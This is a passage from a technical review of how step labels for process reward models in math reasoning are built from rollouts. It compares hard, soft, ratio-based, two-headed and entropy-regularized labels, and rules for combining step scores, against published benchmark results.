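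Soft labels may still limit overconfidence, as the AMCS team argues, because a target of 0.5 stops the PRM from pushing a score towards 0 or 1. But they do not reduce the influence of unreliable estimates. Ten successes in 20 rollouts and two in four both give a target of 0.5, and the AMCS loss weights them equally, although the first estimate is much more reliable. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* similarly objects that cross-entropy on soft labels treats k/N as the true success rate, so the PRM may fit sampling noise. It proposes training on the count itself, as k successes in N trials.

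AMCS produces a useful PRM. The team tested it in beam search, which keeps several partial solutions and uses the PRM to decide which ones to continue. Averaged over four benchmarks, it beat a PRM of the same size trained on PRM800K by 1.5 to 3.9 points, depending on which of four models wrote the solutions. In reinforcement learning, using it as the reward gave 61.6% on MATH500, compared with 55.6% for the PRM that Zhang and colleagues released. But some of the AMCS training problems came from MATH500, which is also a test set, so the MATH500 scores may be too high. The paper's main comparisons do not include a hard-label PRM trained on the same data, so they don't measure how much the soft labels contributed.

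### Whether the loss explains the opposing results

Hard labels did better in the Qwen experiments, but Zhang and colleagues trained them with cross-entropy and the soft labels with squared error. Defenders of soft labels can argue that the loss caused some of the gap. In principle both losses lead to the same place, since for many noisy labels with average r, each is smallest at p = r. They can still train differently. If the score comes from a sigmoid, the gradient of squared error is:

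2(p − y)p(1 − p)

The extra factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the PRM is confident. If a step has a target of 0 but the PRM scores it at 0.99, cross-entropy gives a gradient of 0.99, while squared error gives about 0.02. Squared error can therefore be slow to correct a confident mistake.

Sun and colleagues compared the two losses using only soft labels. They used 180,000 solutions with eight rollouts per step, and trained PRMs from two mathematics models. The table gives accuracy in beam search that keeps eight partial solutions at each stage, averaged over three random seeds.

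| PRM starts from | Loss | MATH-500 (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Squared error | 56.0 | 88.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Cross-entropy | 55.2 | 88.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | Squared error | 42.6 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | Cross-entropy | 46.8 | 84.7 |

With the DeepSeek model, cross-entropy scored about four points higher than squared error on both benchmarks. It also scored higher in the Best-of-N tests at every number of candidates tried, from 8 to 128, though by at most 2.1 points. With the Qwen model, the two losses performed almost equally. Squared error was slightly ahead in beam search on MATH-500 and slightly behind on GSM8K, and the Best-of-N scores were never more than 0.8 points apart.

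The choice of loss can clearly matter, but it probably did not matter much in the Qwen experiments. Zhang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and Sun and colleagues found almost no difference between the losses on that model. On Best-of-8, which both teams ran, the two losses tied on MATH-500 at 24.2%, and cross-entropy led by half a point on GSM8K. The loss might therefore explain part of the 1.1-point advantage that Zhang and colleagues found for hard labels on unfiltered data.

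The loss is less likely to explain the 17-point gap on ProcessBench after filtering, which is about four times the largest difference that Sun and colleagues found. But they did not test whether their PRMs could locate errors, so the effect of the loss on that task is unknown. The loss could even have hidden an advantage for soft labels on the unfiltered data, where the hard-label and soft-label PRMs tied. Retraining the soft-label PRM with cross-entropy would show how much the loss affected these results.

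The multimodal study is a bigger problem for this defence, because Li and colleagues probably used cross-entropy for both kinds of label. They say they kept the training set-up fixed throughout. If that includes the soft-label runs, the loss cannot explain why soft labels did worse.

Using the same loss for hard and soft labels would not resolve the conflicting findings. Luo and colleagues give a single cross-entropy formula for both and found that soft labels did better.

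Fractional targets do not seem harmful in themselves. Xie and colleagues began with any-success labels, after removing rollouts that succeeded only by correcting the step in question. They trained a PRM, replaced any label that differed from its score by more than a set amount with that score, and trained again. A label of 1 could become 0.3, for instance. Over several rounds, the average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 44.3 to 57.4. Some of this gain probably came from nearly reversing wrong labels, which has little to do with softness. Still, the PRM got better at judging correctness while training on some fractional labels. Those fractions reflected the PRM's uncertainty about a step, whereas k/N measures how often a completer solves the problem.

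The comparisons may disagree partly because the teams gathered their data differently. Both results in favour of soft labels come from OmegaPRM's tree search, and both results against them come from data with rollouts at every step of separately written solutions. The tree search explores only prefixes with some successful and some failed rollouts. Luo and colleagues also dropped any problem that the model solved either every time or never in 32 attempts. A tree often contains several continuations of the same prefix, so the PRM can train on different success rates for the same problem, which the problem's overall difficulty cannot explain.

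In the multimodal data, by contrast, the average success rate is 0.86, and only 7.67% of solutions contain both positive and negative steps under the any-success rule. Much of the variation in success rates there may come from problem difficulty, which a PRM could learn without getting better at recognising mistakes. With so few studies, the pattern could be a coincidence. All of them concern mathematics, and none compares hard and soft labels on both kinds of data. Sun and colleagues leave code generation to future work, where results might differ because a program can pass a weak set of tests by accident.

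## The case for labels based on change between steps, or for two labels at once

Hard and soft labels both depend on the success rate after a step, which also reflects how hard the problem is. Suppose the completer solves a word problem 95% of the time and a competition problem 10% of the time. A mistake that halves its chances on the word problem leaves a success rate of 47.5%, well above the rate of about 10% after a sound step in the competition problem. A label based only on the raw rate therefore favours the mistake over the sound step.

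One response is to compare the success rate after a step with the rate before it. Another is to give each step two labels, one for correctness and one for the chance of success.

### Relative progress in GenPRM

*GenPRM* presents a PRM that writes out its reasoning and runs a short Python check before judging a step. Its training labels depend on a ratio:

P = success rate after the step / success rate before the step

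The label is 1 if P is at least ε and 0 otherwise, where ε is 0.8. A step can therefore lower the completer's success rate by up to a fifth of its previous value and still count as correct. In the two problems above, the sound step has a ratio of about 1 and the mistake 0.5, so the same threshold works for both problems.

In the four-step example, where 7, 5, 1 and 0 of eight rollouts succeed, the ratios from the second step on are 5/7, 1/5 and 0, all below 0.8. The first step passes whatever the starting rate was, because that rate is at most 1, so the ratio is at least 7/8. The relative rule therefore places the first error at step 2, while the any-success rule places it at step 4.

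A threshold of 1, which requires that a step not lower the chance of success, can reject sound steps. The success rate before a step is an average over all the next steps the completer might write, weighted by how likely it is to write each one. Unless all those steps are equally promising, some must fall below the average, and these can include sound steps. The conference version, *GenPRM* at AAAI-26, describes a positive step as one that makes the correct answer easier to reach. The longer version also requires the step to be correct, but the ratio measures only whether the step makes the correct answer easier to reach.

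The team started with the 7,500 training problems in MATH and sampled up to 2,048 solutions to each, which they also used to estimate each problem's starting success rate. They then ran 128 rollouts per step on problems with a starting rate below 0.1, 32 on those at 0.9 or above, and 64 on the rest. The starting rate came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the rollouts came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. If the mathematics model is better at these problems, the ratio for the first step is too high, and a mistake there is easier to miss.

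The team compared several labelling rules on ProcessBench. The table gives the average F1 when GenPRM judges each step once and when it averages eight judgements.

| Labelling rule | Threshold | One judgement | Eight judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label, any success | above 0 | 73.2 | 78.5 |
| Rate after minus rate before | −0.1 | 74.1 | 79.4 |
| Rate after minus rate before | −0.3 | 74.1 | 80.2 |
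| Rate after minus rate before | −0.5 | 74.3 | 79.1 |
| Rate after divided by rate before | 0.1 | 73.5 | 78.7 |
| Rate after divided by rate before | 0.5 | 73.5 | 78.9 |
| Rate after divided by rate before | 0.8 | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| Rate after divided by rate before | 1.0 | 72.3 | 79.0 |

At its best threshold, the ratio beats the any-success rule by 2.0 points in both columns. The gain is modest, and the team reports no repeated training runs. Written reasoning matters far more, since a PRM trained on the same data without it scored 60.0.

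The gain is also largest on the easiest problems. With one judgement, the ratio raised the GSM8K score from 72.9 to 78.7 but lowered the OlympiadBench score from 73.2 to 72.2. This makes sense if the ratio mainly removes pseudo-positives, which should be most common on problems that are easy for the completer. On hard problems, the any-success rule with 64 or 128 rollouts already accepts most sound steps, so the ratio has fewer labels to correct.

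Consensus filtering removes about 51% of GenPRM's data, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Every remaining label matches the language-model judge's, whichever rule produced it. If the team filtered the data the same way for each comparison, the rule determined which solutions stayed in the training set but not how their steps were labelled.

If the success rate before a step is 0.3, the step can lower it by at most 0.3, so a difference threshold of −0.5 would accept the step even if every rollout from it failed. This threshold still did well, scoring 74.3, perhaps because the judge had removed the worst labels.

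### What division does to the noise

A ratio combines the errors of two estimates, and it becomes unstable when the denominator is small. With eight rollouts before a step and eight after it, one lost success lowers the ratio from 1 to 0.875 if all eight succeeded before the step, but from 1 to 0.5 if only two did.

More rollouts help, but very hard problems need a great many. Suppose a sound step leaves the true success rate at 0.05, and the pipeline runs 128 rollouts before the step and 128 after it, as GenPRM does for problems this hard. About six rollouts should succeed each time, but chance will push the ratio of the estimated success rates below 0.8 about 33% of the time. For a sound step that keeps the rate at 0.8, with 64 rollouts before and 64 after, this happens less than 1% of the time. The any-success rule would reject the step in the hard problem only about once in 700 attempts.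 The ratio rule is designed to remove the effect of difficulty, but noise still makes it reject sound steps more often on hard problems.

Step 2 in the four-step example shows the same problem at a higher success rate. If the true rate had stayed at 0.75, two sets of eight rollouts would still give a ratio below 0.8 about 19% of the time. A fall from seven successes to five is therefore weak evidence of a mistake.

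Errors in neighbouring labels are also correlated, because each estimate is the numerator of one step's label and the denominator of the next. A lucky set of rollouts makes one step look better and the next look worse.

Subtracting the rates avoids the small denominator, but it makes mistakes on hard problems difficult to detect. A fatal mistake that lowers the rate from 0.05 to 0 changes it by only −0.05, so the step would pass every difference threshold in the table.

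### Measuring progress with a separate prover

GenPRM uses the change in success rate to get a better yes-or-no label. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue for rewarding the change itself. They measure it under a separate model, the prover, instead of the model the PRM will guide. *GenPRM* describes their approach as "advantage modeling". In reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action is how much better it is than the model's average choice in the same situation.

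The prover has to suit the problem. If a model almost never solves it, its success rate will be near 0 before and after every step, so its rollouts provide little information about which steps help. The same is true of a model that can recover from almost any mistake, because its rate will be near 1 throughout. A prover of intermediate ability can have larger changes in success rate. In the four-step example, the completer's successes fall from five to one at step 3, but a much stronger model's might fall only from eight to seven.

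This is a good reason to consider measures of progress other than the guided model's own success rate. But progress then depends on the prover as well as the step. The same step can help one prover and not another, so someone has to choose which prover to use.

### Two labels in BiRM

*Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* keeps correctness and the chance of success apart. It presents BiRM, a model with two output layers, or heads, on a shared language model. One head learns whether each step is correct, using yes-or-no labels from DeepSeek-V3, a large language model. The other is a value head, which learns the chance of success from eight rollouts per step. Training minimises the sum of their squared errors, with a weight c on the value part:

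L = L(correctness) + c · L(value)

To score a partial solution, BiRM combines the two outputs:

f = g + βh

Here g combines the correctness scores of the steps so far, h is the predicted chance of success, and β sets how much h counts. The idea comes from A*, a search algorithm that ranks paths by the cost so far plus an estimate of the cost still to come.

With two labels, BiRM can distinguish a wrong step from a sound one even when both have the same rollout success rate. At step 3 in the four-step example, the value label is 0.125 in either case, but the correctness label should be 0 if the step is wrong and 1 if it is sound. This depends on DeepSeek-V3 labeling the step correctly, since the correctness labels include any errors it makes.

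BiRM also compares soft and hard labels for the value head alone. It includes a third option, which labels every step by whether the solution's final answer is correct and needs no rollouts. The table shows Best-of-N accuracy with Qwen2.5-7B as the base model. Gaokao2023 is a mathematics test set from outside the training data.

| Value label | MATH-500, best of 128 (%) | MATH-500, best of 512 (%) | Gaokao2023, best of 128 (%) | Gaokao2023, best of 512 (%) |
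|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary PRM) | 60.3 | 58.4 | 45.8 | 47.3 |
| Final answer copied to every step | 61.8 | 61.1 | 46.8 | 49.4 |
| Hard, any success | 62.1 | 62.8 | 47.3 | 49.7 |
| Soft | 62.4 | 63.4 | 47.7 | 50.4 |

Soft labels beat hard ones in all four tests, by 0.3 to 0.7 points. With Llama3.1-8B as the base model, they led by 0.2 or 0.3 points in each of the same tests. The gaps are small, but all of them favor soft labels. Soft labels suit this role because the low scores they give to correct steps in hard problems matter much less when another head handles correctness.

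Most of the improvement comes from having a value head at all. Even the copied labels, which take the least work to produce of the three, beat the ordinary PRM in every column. The value head also helped in search. On MATH-500 with Llama3.1-8B and 100 samples in total, beam search reached 46.1% with BiRM and 42.3% with the ordinary PRM.

Some of this gain may come simply from combining two scores. The BiRM team also applied their formula to separate outcome and process reward models that another group had trained. When choosing among 256 solutions, the combination reached 57.8%, compared with 56.6% for the process model and 51.4% for the outcome model. Some improvement is therefore possible without joint training.

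### A label between soft and hard

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, keep a single label but change how it combines the rollouts. They start from a common form of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers and penalises it for moving away from its original behaviour. A setting η controls this penalty, which gets weaker as η rises. From this they derive the label for a partial solution:

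y = (1/η) ln(average of e^(η × outcome))

The average runs over rollouts from the original model, and the outcome is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. If k of N rollouts succeed, the formula becomes:

y = (1/η) ln(1 − k/N + (k/N)e^η)

As η approaches 0, the label approaches k/N, the soft label. As η grows without limit, the label approaches 1 whenever at least one rollout succeeds, which is the any-success rule. The counts from the four-step example show what happens in between:

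| Successes out of 8 | Soft label | η = 2 | η = 10 | Any-success rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.943 | 0.987 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.804 | 0.953 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.294 | 0.792 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The derivation gives the any-success rule a new interpretation. One successful continuation is enough if later training can change the model freely, because the model can learn to produce that continuation every time. But if the model has to stay close to its original behaviour, how often it already succeeds matters.

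The team ran 16 rollouts per step and trained PRMs from Llama-3.1-8B. They built one dataset with a Mistral model and another with a DeepSeek mathematics model, setting η to 2 for the first and 10 for the second. These are the Best-of-64 results, averaged over five repeats:

| Source of rollouts | Test set | Soft (%) | Hard, m = 1 (%) | Entropy-regularized (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | GSM8K | 88.9 | 89.1 | 89.5 |
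| Mistral | MATH500 | 39.7 | 40.1 | 41.3 |
| DeepSeek | GSM8K | 89.6 | 89.3 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek | MATH500 | 50.9 | 53.1 | 53.5 |

The new label scores highest each time, but it beats the any-success rule by only 0.4 to 1.2 points. Soft labels trail hard ones by 2.2 points on MATH500 with the DeepSeek data, though the two are nearly equal on GSM8K. All three PRMs used cross-entropy, so a difference in loss cannot explain the MATH500 gap.

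The differences also appeared when the team used the PRMs to choose training data. The team sampled 16 solutions per problem, picked the best one with each PRM, and fine-tuned the original model on the chosen solutions. The Mistral model's accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6% to 30.4% with soft labels, 31.5% with hard labels and 32.5% with entropy-regularized labels.

The case for a particular value of η is weaker. In a separate sweep with the Mistral data, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that η = 15 worked best on GSM8K and η = 1 or 2 on MATH. The GSM8K result is fairly clear, with Best-of-64 accuracy rising from 86.1% at η = 0.1 to 88.8% at η = 15. On MATH, accuracy was 40.2% at η = 2, 37.4% at η = 5 and 40.2% again at η = 15. With 500 test problems, this uneven pattern could easily be noise. The sweep also used the same test sets as the main results. If the team used it to choose η, the entropy-regularized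 PRM had an advantage over the other two, which have no η to tune.

The advantage of entropy-regularized PRMs over those trained with the *Math-Shepherd* method did not appear in an outside check, the BiRM experiments. With three different base models, the entropy-regularized PRMs averaged 58.8%, 66.2% and 50.6%, while the *Math-Shepherd* PRMs averaged 59.0%, 66.3% and 51.3%.

The formula also doesn't separate a step's quality from the problem's difficulty. For a given η, two steps with the same count get the same label, whatever the success rate was before each one.

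### Net information gain

Royer, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Monte Carlo Net Information Gain*, measure change without running rollouts from each step. They first sample many complete solutions to a problem and sort the final answers into correct and wrong ones. After each step of a solution, they compute how likely a language model is to give each of these answers next. The label depends on the likeliest correct answer and the likeliest wrong one:

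net(i) = ln p(likeliest correct answer after step i) − ln p(likeliest wrong answer after step i)

gain(i) = net(i) − net(0)

Here net(0) is the value before the first step. Suppose the most likely correct answer starts with a probability of 0.02 and the most likely wrong one with 0.08. After a step, these probabilities become 0.06 and 0.03. The correct answer has gone from a quarter as likely as the wrong one to twice as likely, so the gain is ln 8, or about 2.08.

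The label is 1 if the gain exceeds a threshold τ. Like GenPRM's ratio, the gain accounts for how hard the problem was at the start, but it measures change since the beginning, not since the previous step. If good early steps produce a gain of 5 and a mistake lowers it to 3, the mistaken step still gets a label of 1 whenever τ is below 3.

The method's clearest advantage is that it needs less computation. In the team's comparison, it processed 110 million tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads or writes), while OmegaPRM's binary search processed 820 million and *Math-Shepherd*'s rollouts processed 4.8 billion. The computation also grows only in proportion to the number of steps, because the model scores existing answers instead of writing new solutions from every prefix.

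An 8-billion-parameter PRM trained on these labels scored 73.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 70.1 for a simpler version that tracks only the likelihood of one reference answer. Royer and colleagues found that the simpler version performs poorly on long answers such as computer programs, where one misplaced token can make an otherwise correct answer wrong.

The results for choosing among solutions are less convincing evidence for step labels. Across seven benchmarks in mathematics, programming, database queries and medicine, the PRM averaged 62.3%, while an outcome reward model the team trained for comparison averaged 62.1%. The PRM led more clearly on physics problems from outside the training data, 14.7% to 10.4%. The team did not train a PRM on rollout labels for the same solutions, so the results do not show whether information gain makes better labels or only ones that take less compute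 to produce.

### Moving the threshold

GenPRM replaces a cutoff on the count with a cutoff on the ratio. This is better in principle, because the same ratio can mean the same thing in easy and hard problems. But the cutoff of 0.8 is still a choice, and it allows gradual decline. Five steps in a row could each keep 80% of the previous success rate, taking it from 0.9 to below 0.3 without any step being labeled 0. GenPRM also compared thresholds on ProcessBench, the benchmark for its main results, so some of the advantage of 0.8 may come from choosing the best of several scores.

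Net information gain moves the threshold to τ, with a separate value for mathematics, Python and database queries. Royer and colleagues choose the value whose step labels, multiplied together, best predict whether the final answer is right. They leave out the last step, since it contains the answer. Choosing τ this way requires no human step labels, but it ties the threshold to final answers, so a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning pushes τ towards accepting the faulty steps.

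The entropy-regularized label has no cutoff, but η determines how close a single success comes to counting as full success. One success in eight rollouts gives a label of 0.294 at η = 2 and 0.792 at η = 10, and the team used both values of η in their main experiments.

BiRM comes closest to removing the cutoff. With soft value labels, there is no need to convert rollout counts to a yes or no, and its correctness labels don't come from counts. Users still have to choose β, the weight on correctness relative to the chance of success. Unlike a cutoff, β can be changed after training without new labels, so the same model could use one β to guide a search and another to rank finished solutions.

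## Whether a label should record correctness or the chance of success

BiRM needs two outputs because a step's correctness and its chance of success are different quantities. Correctness depends on the step and what comes before it. The chance of success also depends on how much of the problem remains and which model finishes it.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. Because later steps can inherit an error, the paper labels prefixes, and a prefix is correct only if it contains no error. Once a prefix is incorrect, every longer prefix that extends it is incorrect too. By contrast, a success rate can fall at one step and rise at the next, and it always ends at 1 if the final answer is right.

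Methods that run no rollouts can also end up predicting the chance of success. *AutoPSV* (2024) first trains a model by labeling every step of a solution with whether the final answer is correct. With squared error, the best score for a prefix is then the probability that the final answer will be correct. Soft labels estimate the same probability when the completer is the model that wrote the solutions.

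### Repaired errors and unfinished sound steps

Rollout labels go wrong when a completer repairs an error. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the problem asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The solution correctly finds 3 × 7 × 481 but then treats 481 as prime and answers 484. Since 481 = 13 × 37, the right answer is 40. A completer that checks 481 can still reach 40 after the false step, and a PRM trained on any-success labels scored that step 0.889.

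The opposite problem arises when a completer fails after a sound step. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a subtraction in base 3, where the same PRM gave a correct conversion of one number a score of only 0.403. The example is not very convincing, because the problem is easy and a completer should rarely fail on it. The printed line also has a 1 where there should be a 2, although its total is right. A second PRM, trained after the team had reclassified some successful rollouts as failures, scored the step 0.906. Reclassifying rollouts this way can only lower labels, so it cannot have corrected a label that was too low. A clearer example is a sound opening step in a competition problem that the completer rarely solves.

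Xie and colleagues also compared any-success labels with human labels on part of the PRM800K test set, using seven Qwen2.5 models as completers. The two sets of labels agreed 61.0% to 66.5% of the time, depending on the completer. Larger completers did not reliably produce higher agreement. A 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model was one of the two best, at 66.5%, while a 32-billion-parameter general model reached 63.1%.

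### Why a stronger completer does not solve the problem

A stronger completer correctly finishes more of the solutions that are sound so far, but it also repairs more mistakes. The following table illustrates this with made-up success rates and eight rollouts per step.

| Completer | Step | Success rate | Chance that the any-success label is wrong | Chance that a cutoff of 4 gives the wrong label |
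|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Wrong | 0.05 | 34% | under 1% |
| Weak | Sound | 0.10 | 43% | over 99% |
| Strong | Wrong | 0.40 | 98% | 41% |
| Strong | Sound | 0.60 | under 1% | 17% |

With the strong completer, the any-success rule almost always accepts both the sound step and the wrong one. Soft labels need no cutoff, but they average 0.40 for the wrong step with the strong completer and 0.10 for the sound step with the weak completer.

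More rollouts would not fix this. With unlimited rollouts, the any-success rule would label all four steps correct, a cutoff at half the rollouts would still label the weak completer's sound step incorrect, and the soft labels would converge to the success rates in the table.

Checking how each rollout succeeded can reduce the first kind of error. Xie and colleagues had a language model check whether each successful rollout explicitly revised the step in question, and they counted those that did as failures for that step. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, agreement with the human labels rose by 7.2 points for the 7-billion general completer, 6.8 for the 14-billion one and 3.6 for the 32-billion one, but by only 1.4 to 2.8 points for the four mathematics models. The general models may repair more errors in their rollouts, though the gain did not consistently increase with model size.

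The corrected labels also produced a better PRM. Its average F1 on ProcessBench was 44.3, compared with 30.4 for a PRM trained on the original labels. On GSM8K, it located the error in 55.6% of faulty solutions, up from 33.2%, and still approved slightly more of the error-free ones. On OlympiadBench, however, it approved only 61.2% of the error-free solutions, up from 60.1%. We would expect these results if the correction removes false positives but not false negatives, since a failed rollout provides no similar clue that the step before it was sound.

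Comparing existing datasets is a poor way to measure the effect of the completer. Zhang and colleagues trained one PRM on the *Math-Shepherd* data and another on their own rollout labels. On error-free OlympiadBench solutions, the first approved 93.8% and the second 41.3%. *Math-Shepherd* used an older and probably weaker completer, which might be expected to cause more false alarms on hard problems, yet its PRM raised fewer. But the two datasets also contain different problems and solutions, and any of these differences could explain the result.

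### When the choice of test decides the winner

Zhang and colleagues labelled one set of solutions in two ways, with any-success rollouts and with a language-model judge, and trained a PRM on each set of labels. They compared both with a PRM trained on the human labels of PRM800K. On Best-of-8, the rollout PRM scored highest at 65.9%, followed by the judge PRM at 65.3% and the human-label PRM at 64.9%. The order was reversed on ProcessBench, where the average F1 was 56.5 for the human-label PRM, 46.5 for the judge PRM and 40.1 for the rollout PRM.

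The tests disagree partly because many right answers come from faulty reasoning. Zhang and colleagues had people check solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct that ended in the right answer, and the checkers found errors in 5.1% of those for GSM8K, 11.9% for MATH, 27.4% for OlympiadBench and 43.4% for Omni-MATH. The ProcessBench annotators also found right answers with faulty reasoning. A PRM that predicts success should score these flawed solutions highly by the end, which helps it on Best-of-8 but hurts it on ProcessBench.

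ProcessBench has 521 solutions with a right answer and a wrong step. On these, the human-label PRM located the error 38.2% of the time on average, compared with 26.2% for the judge's PRM, 22.2% for the rollout PRM and 3.8% for the PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* data. The PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on consensus-filtered data reached 53.9%, or 58.1% in its 72-billion-parameter version. These averages give the seven cases from GSM8K as much weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH, so small differences mean little, though the gap between 3.8% and 53.9% is large.

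If at least one Best-of-N candidate is sound throughout, a PRM that judged correctness perfectly could pick it, and its answer would be right. Such a PRM would be at a disadvantage only when every candidate with the right answer contains a mistake. Its scores would then give no basis for choosing those candidates over ones with wrong answers, whereas the scores of a PRM that predicts success would.

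Such cases should be most common on hard problems, but the rollout PRM's lead does not come from the hardest benchmark, OlympiadBench, where it scored 43.6% and the human-label PRM scored 44.0%. Most of its one-point average lead comes from Minerva Math, where it scored 41.9% and the human-label PRM scored 37.1%. On the other six benchmarks, its average lead is about 0.4 points. The reversal also does not hold for all PRMs trained on rollout labels. The PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* data came last on both tests, and in the Qwen team's first trial the soft-label PRM was behind the human-label one on both.

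Outcome reward models give clearer evidence that a model can be good at choosing answers but poor at locating mistakes. Zhang and colleagues had one such model, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, score each prefix of the ProcessBench solutions separately. Its average F1 was 38.9, close to that of the much smaller rollout PRMs, but it scored 68.9% on Best-of-8, higher than any of the 7-billion-parameter PRMs.

A PRM can choose good answers and also score well on ProcessBench. The 72-billion-parameter PRM trained on filtered labels scored 69.3% on Best-of-8 and 78.3 on ProcessBench.

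Zhang and colleagues themselves suggest that value models, which predict success, may suit search better, because a step can be correct without leading to a solution. They also propose combining the two kinds of score, but test neither idea. In their search experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct proposed eight versions of each next step, and they kept the one that a PRM scored highest. With their 72-billion-parameter PRM, this reached 66.6%, almost the same as using the outcome reward model to choose among eight complete solutions (66.5%).

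### Combining the step scores

How best to combine step scores into one score for a solution depends on what the step scores mean. If each is the probability that a step is sound given that all earlier steps are, their product is the probability that the whole solution is sound. Taking the lowest score also makes sense, because the probability that the whole solution is sound cannot exceed it.

When the scores are success probabilities, each one is a new estimate of the same event, reaching the right answer, so multiplying them counts that event several times. The last score uses the most information because the PRM computes it from the whole solution. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using the last score for PRMs trained on rollouts.

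The choice of label can matter. Suppose solution A takes an unusual approach that completers often fail to finish correctly, but it reaches the right answer. Solution B starts with a familiar approach and then makes a mistake that the PRM only partly detects.

| | Step scores | Product | Lowest | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A (right) | 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 | 0.114 | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| Solution B (wrong) | 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.118 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

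The product and the lowest score both favour B because they penalise A for its difficult start, while the last score favours A. A perfect PRM would give B a last score of 0, and all three rules would pick A. The choice of rule therefore matters because PRMs make mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues tested the three rules on PRMs trained with different labels. These are the average Best-of-8 results:

| Training labels | Product (%) | Lowest (%) | Last (%) |
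|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, any success | 65.9 | 64.1 | 66.7 |
| Rollouts, *Math-Shepherd* data | 64.3 | 64.9 | 65.4 |
| Language-model judge | 65.3 | 65.6 | 65.3 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 64.9 | 65.6 | 64.7 |

The results fit the theory fairly well, since both rollout PRMs do best with the last score and the other two with the lowest. The rule also changes which labels appear better. With the last score, the any-success PRM beats the human-label PRM by 2.0 points, but with the lowest score it loses by 1.5. The opposite rankings on Best-of-8 and ProcessBench therefore depend partly on the Qwen team's decision to multiply the scores.

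The advice to use the last score does not hold for every PRM trained on rollouts. Zhang and colleagues also tested three public ones, the original *Math-Shepherd* PRM and two from RLHFlow, a group that used a similar method. None of the three did best with the last score. The PRM that Zhang and colleagues had trained on *Math-Shepherd* data also stopped doing best with the last score when the candidate solutions came from a 72-billion-parameter model. One of the RLHFlow PRMs scored 69.4% with the product and 66.6% with the last score, mostly because of a 16-point gap on MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice questions. The advice for correctness labels has firmer support, because the human-label PRM did worst with the last score on both sets of candidates.

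Zhang and colleagues also measured how often the lowest score falls on the final step, which contains the answer. If it usually does, even the lowest-score rule mostly measures whether the answer looks correct. This happened in 44.5% of solutions with the original *Math-Shepherd* PRM, but in only 9.8% with the PRM they trained on the same public data. The human-label PRM was in between, at 26.8%. Rollout labels alone therefore do not seem to make a PRM's scores depend mainly on the final answer.

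### Giving high scores more weight

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached a related conclusion in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*. They are a different team from the one behind *Math-Shepherd*, but they developed a similar method at about the same time. Their method, model-induced process supervision (MiPS), trains on soft labels. They tested it with Google's PaLM 2 models on GSM8K and MATH, and on MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks.

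In a comparison of ten ways to combine step scores, rules that gave more weight to high scores generally worked better. The highest score, the sum of log-odds and the average odds all did well, while the product and the lowest score did worse than an ordinary outcome reward model. A proposed explanation is that soft labels underestimate correctness when the completer is imperfect, so low scores are less reliable than high ones.

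Wang and colleagues found that early steps usually received lower scores, so they seldom determined a solution's highest score. Using the highest score is therefore closer to using the last one, which reduces the risk of rewarding a solution that begins well and then goes wrong. Scores from the last few steps improved the results, but adding those from the early steps often made them worse. On MBPP, adding up the log-odds of every step gave 54.2%, below the 56.8% of an outcome reward model. Using only the last three steps gave 57.8%.

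The best rule also depended on whether the labels were hard or soft. In a smaller experiment on GSM8K, the team trained PRMs from three 7-billion-parameter models with both soft and any-success labels:

| Label and rule | Llemma (%) | MetaMath Llemma (%) | MetaMath Mistral (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, highest score | 54.7 | 72.4 | 80.3 |
| Soft, lowest score | 51.2 | 70.1 | 77.8 |
| Any success, highest score | 50.2 | 68.9 | 78.1 |
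| Any success, lowest score | 52.4 | 70.8 | 79.2 |

On all three models, soft labels work better with the highest step score, and any-success labels work better with the lowest. In both cases, the score used is the more trustworthy one. An any-success label of 0 means that every rollout failed, while a label of 1 may come from a single lucky rollout. A soft label near 1 requires many successes, but a sound step can easily get a low value.

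A comparison that uses only one rule can therefore favour one kind of label. When a solution is rated by its highest step score, soft labels do 2.2 to 4.5 points better than hard labels, but when it is rated by its lowest, they do 0.7 to 1.4 points worse. Similarly, in *MM-PRM*, switching from the lowest to the highest score helped the soft-label PRM and slightly hurt the hard-label one. The Qwen team's comparison of hard and soft labels did not include the highest score, the rule that suited soft labels better here.

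### Solutions that correct themselves

Correctness and the chance of success differ most clearly in a solution that contains an error and later fixes it. Reasoning models often produce such solutions, abandoning a flawed approach and starting again. The success rates in the example below are invented.

| Step | No error so far | Step sound in itself | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sets up the equation | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
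| 2. Makes a sign error | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3. Notices the error and corrects it | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 4. Gives the right answer | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Under the definition in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, the solution remains incorrect after step 2, even though step 3 corrects the mistake. This definition helps find the first error but seems too harsh for judging the finished solution. Labelling each step separately gives credit for the correction, but someone must decide which later steps still rely on the error. The success rate recovers without that decision. The any-success rule would probably label all four steps 1 and miss the error.

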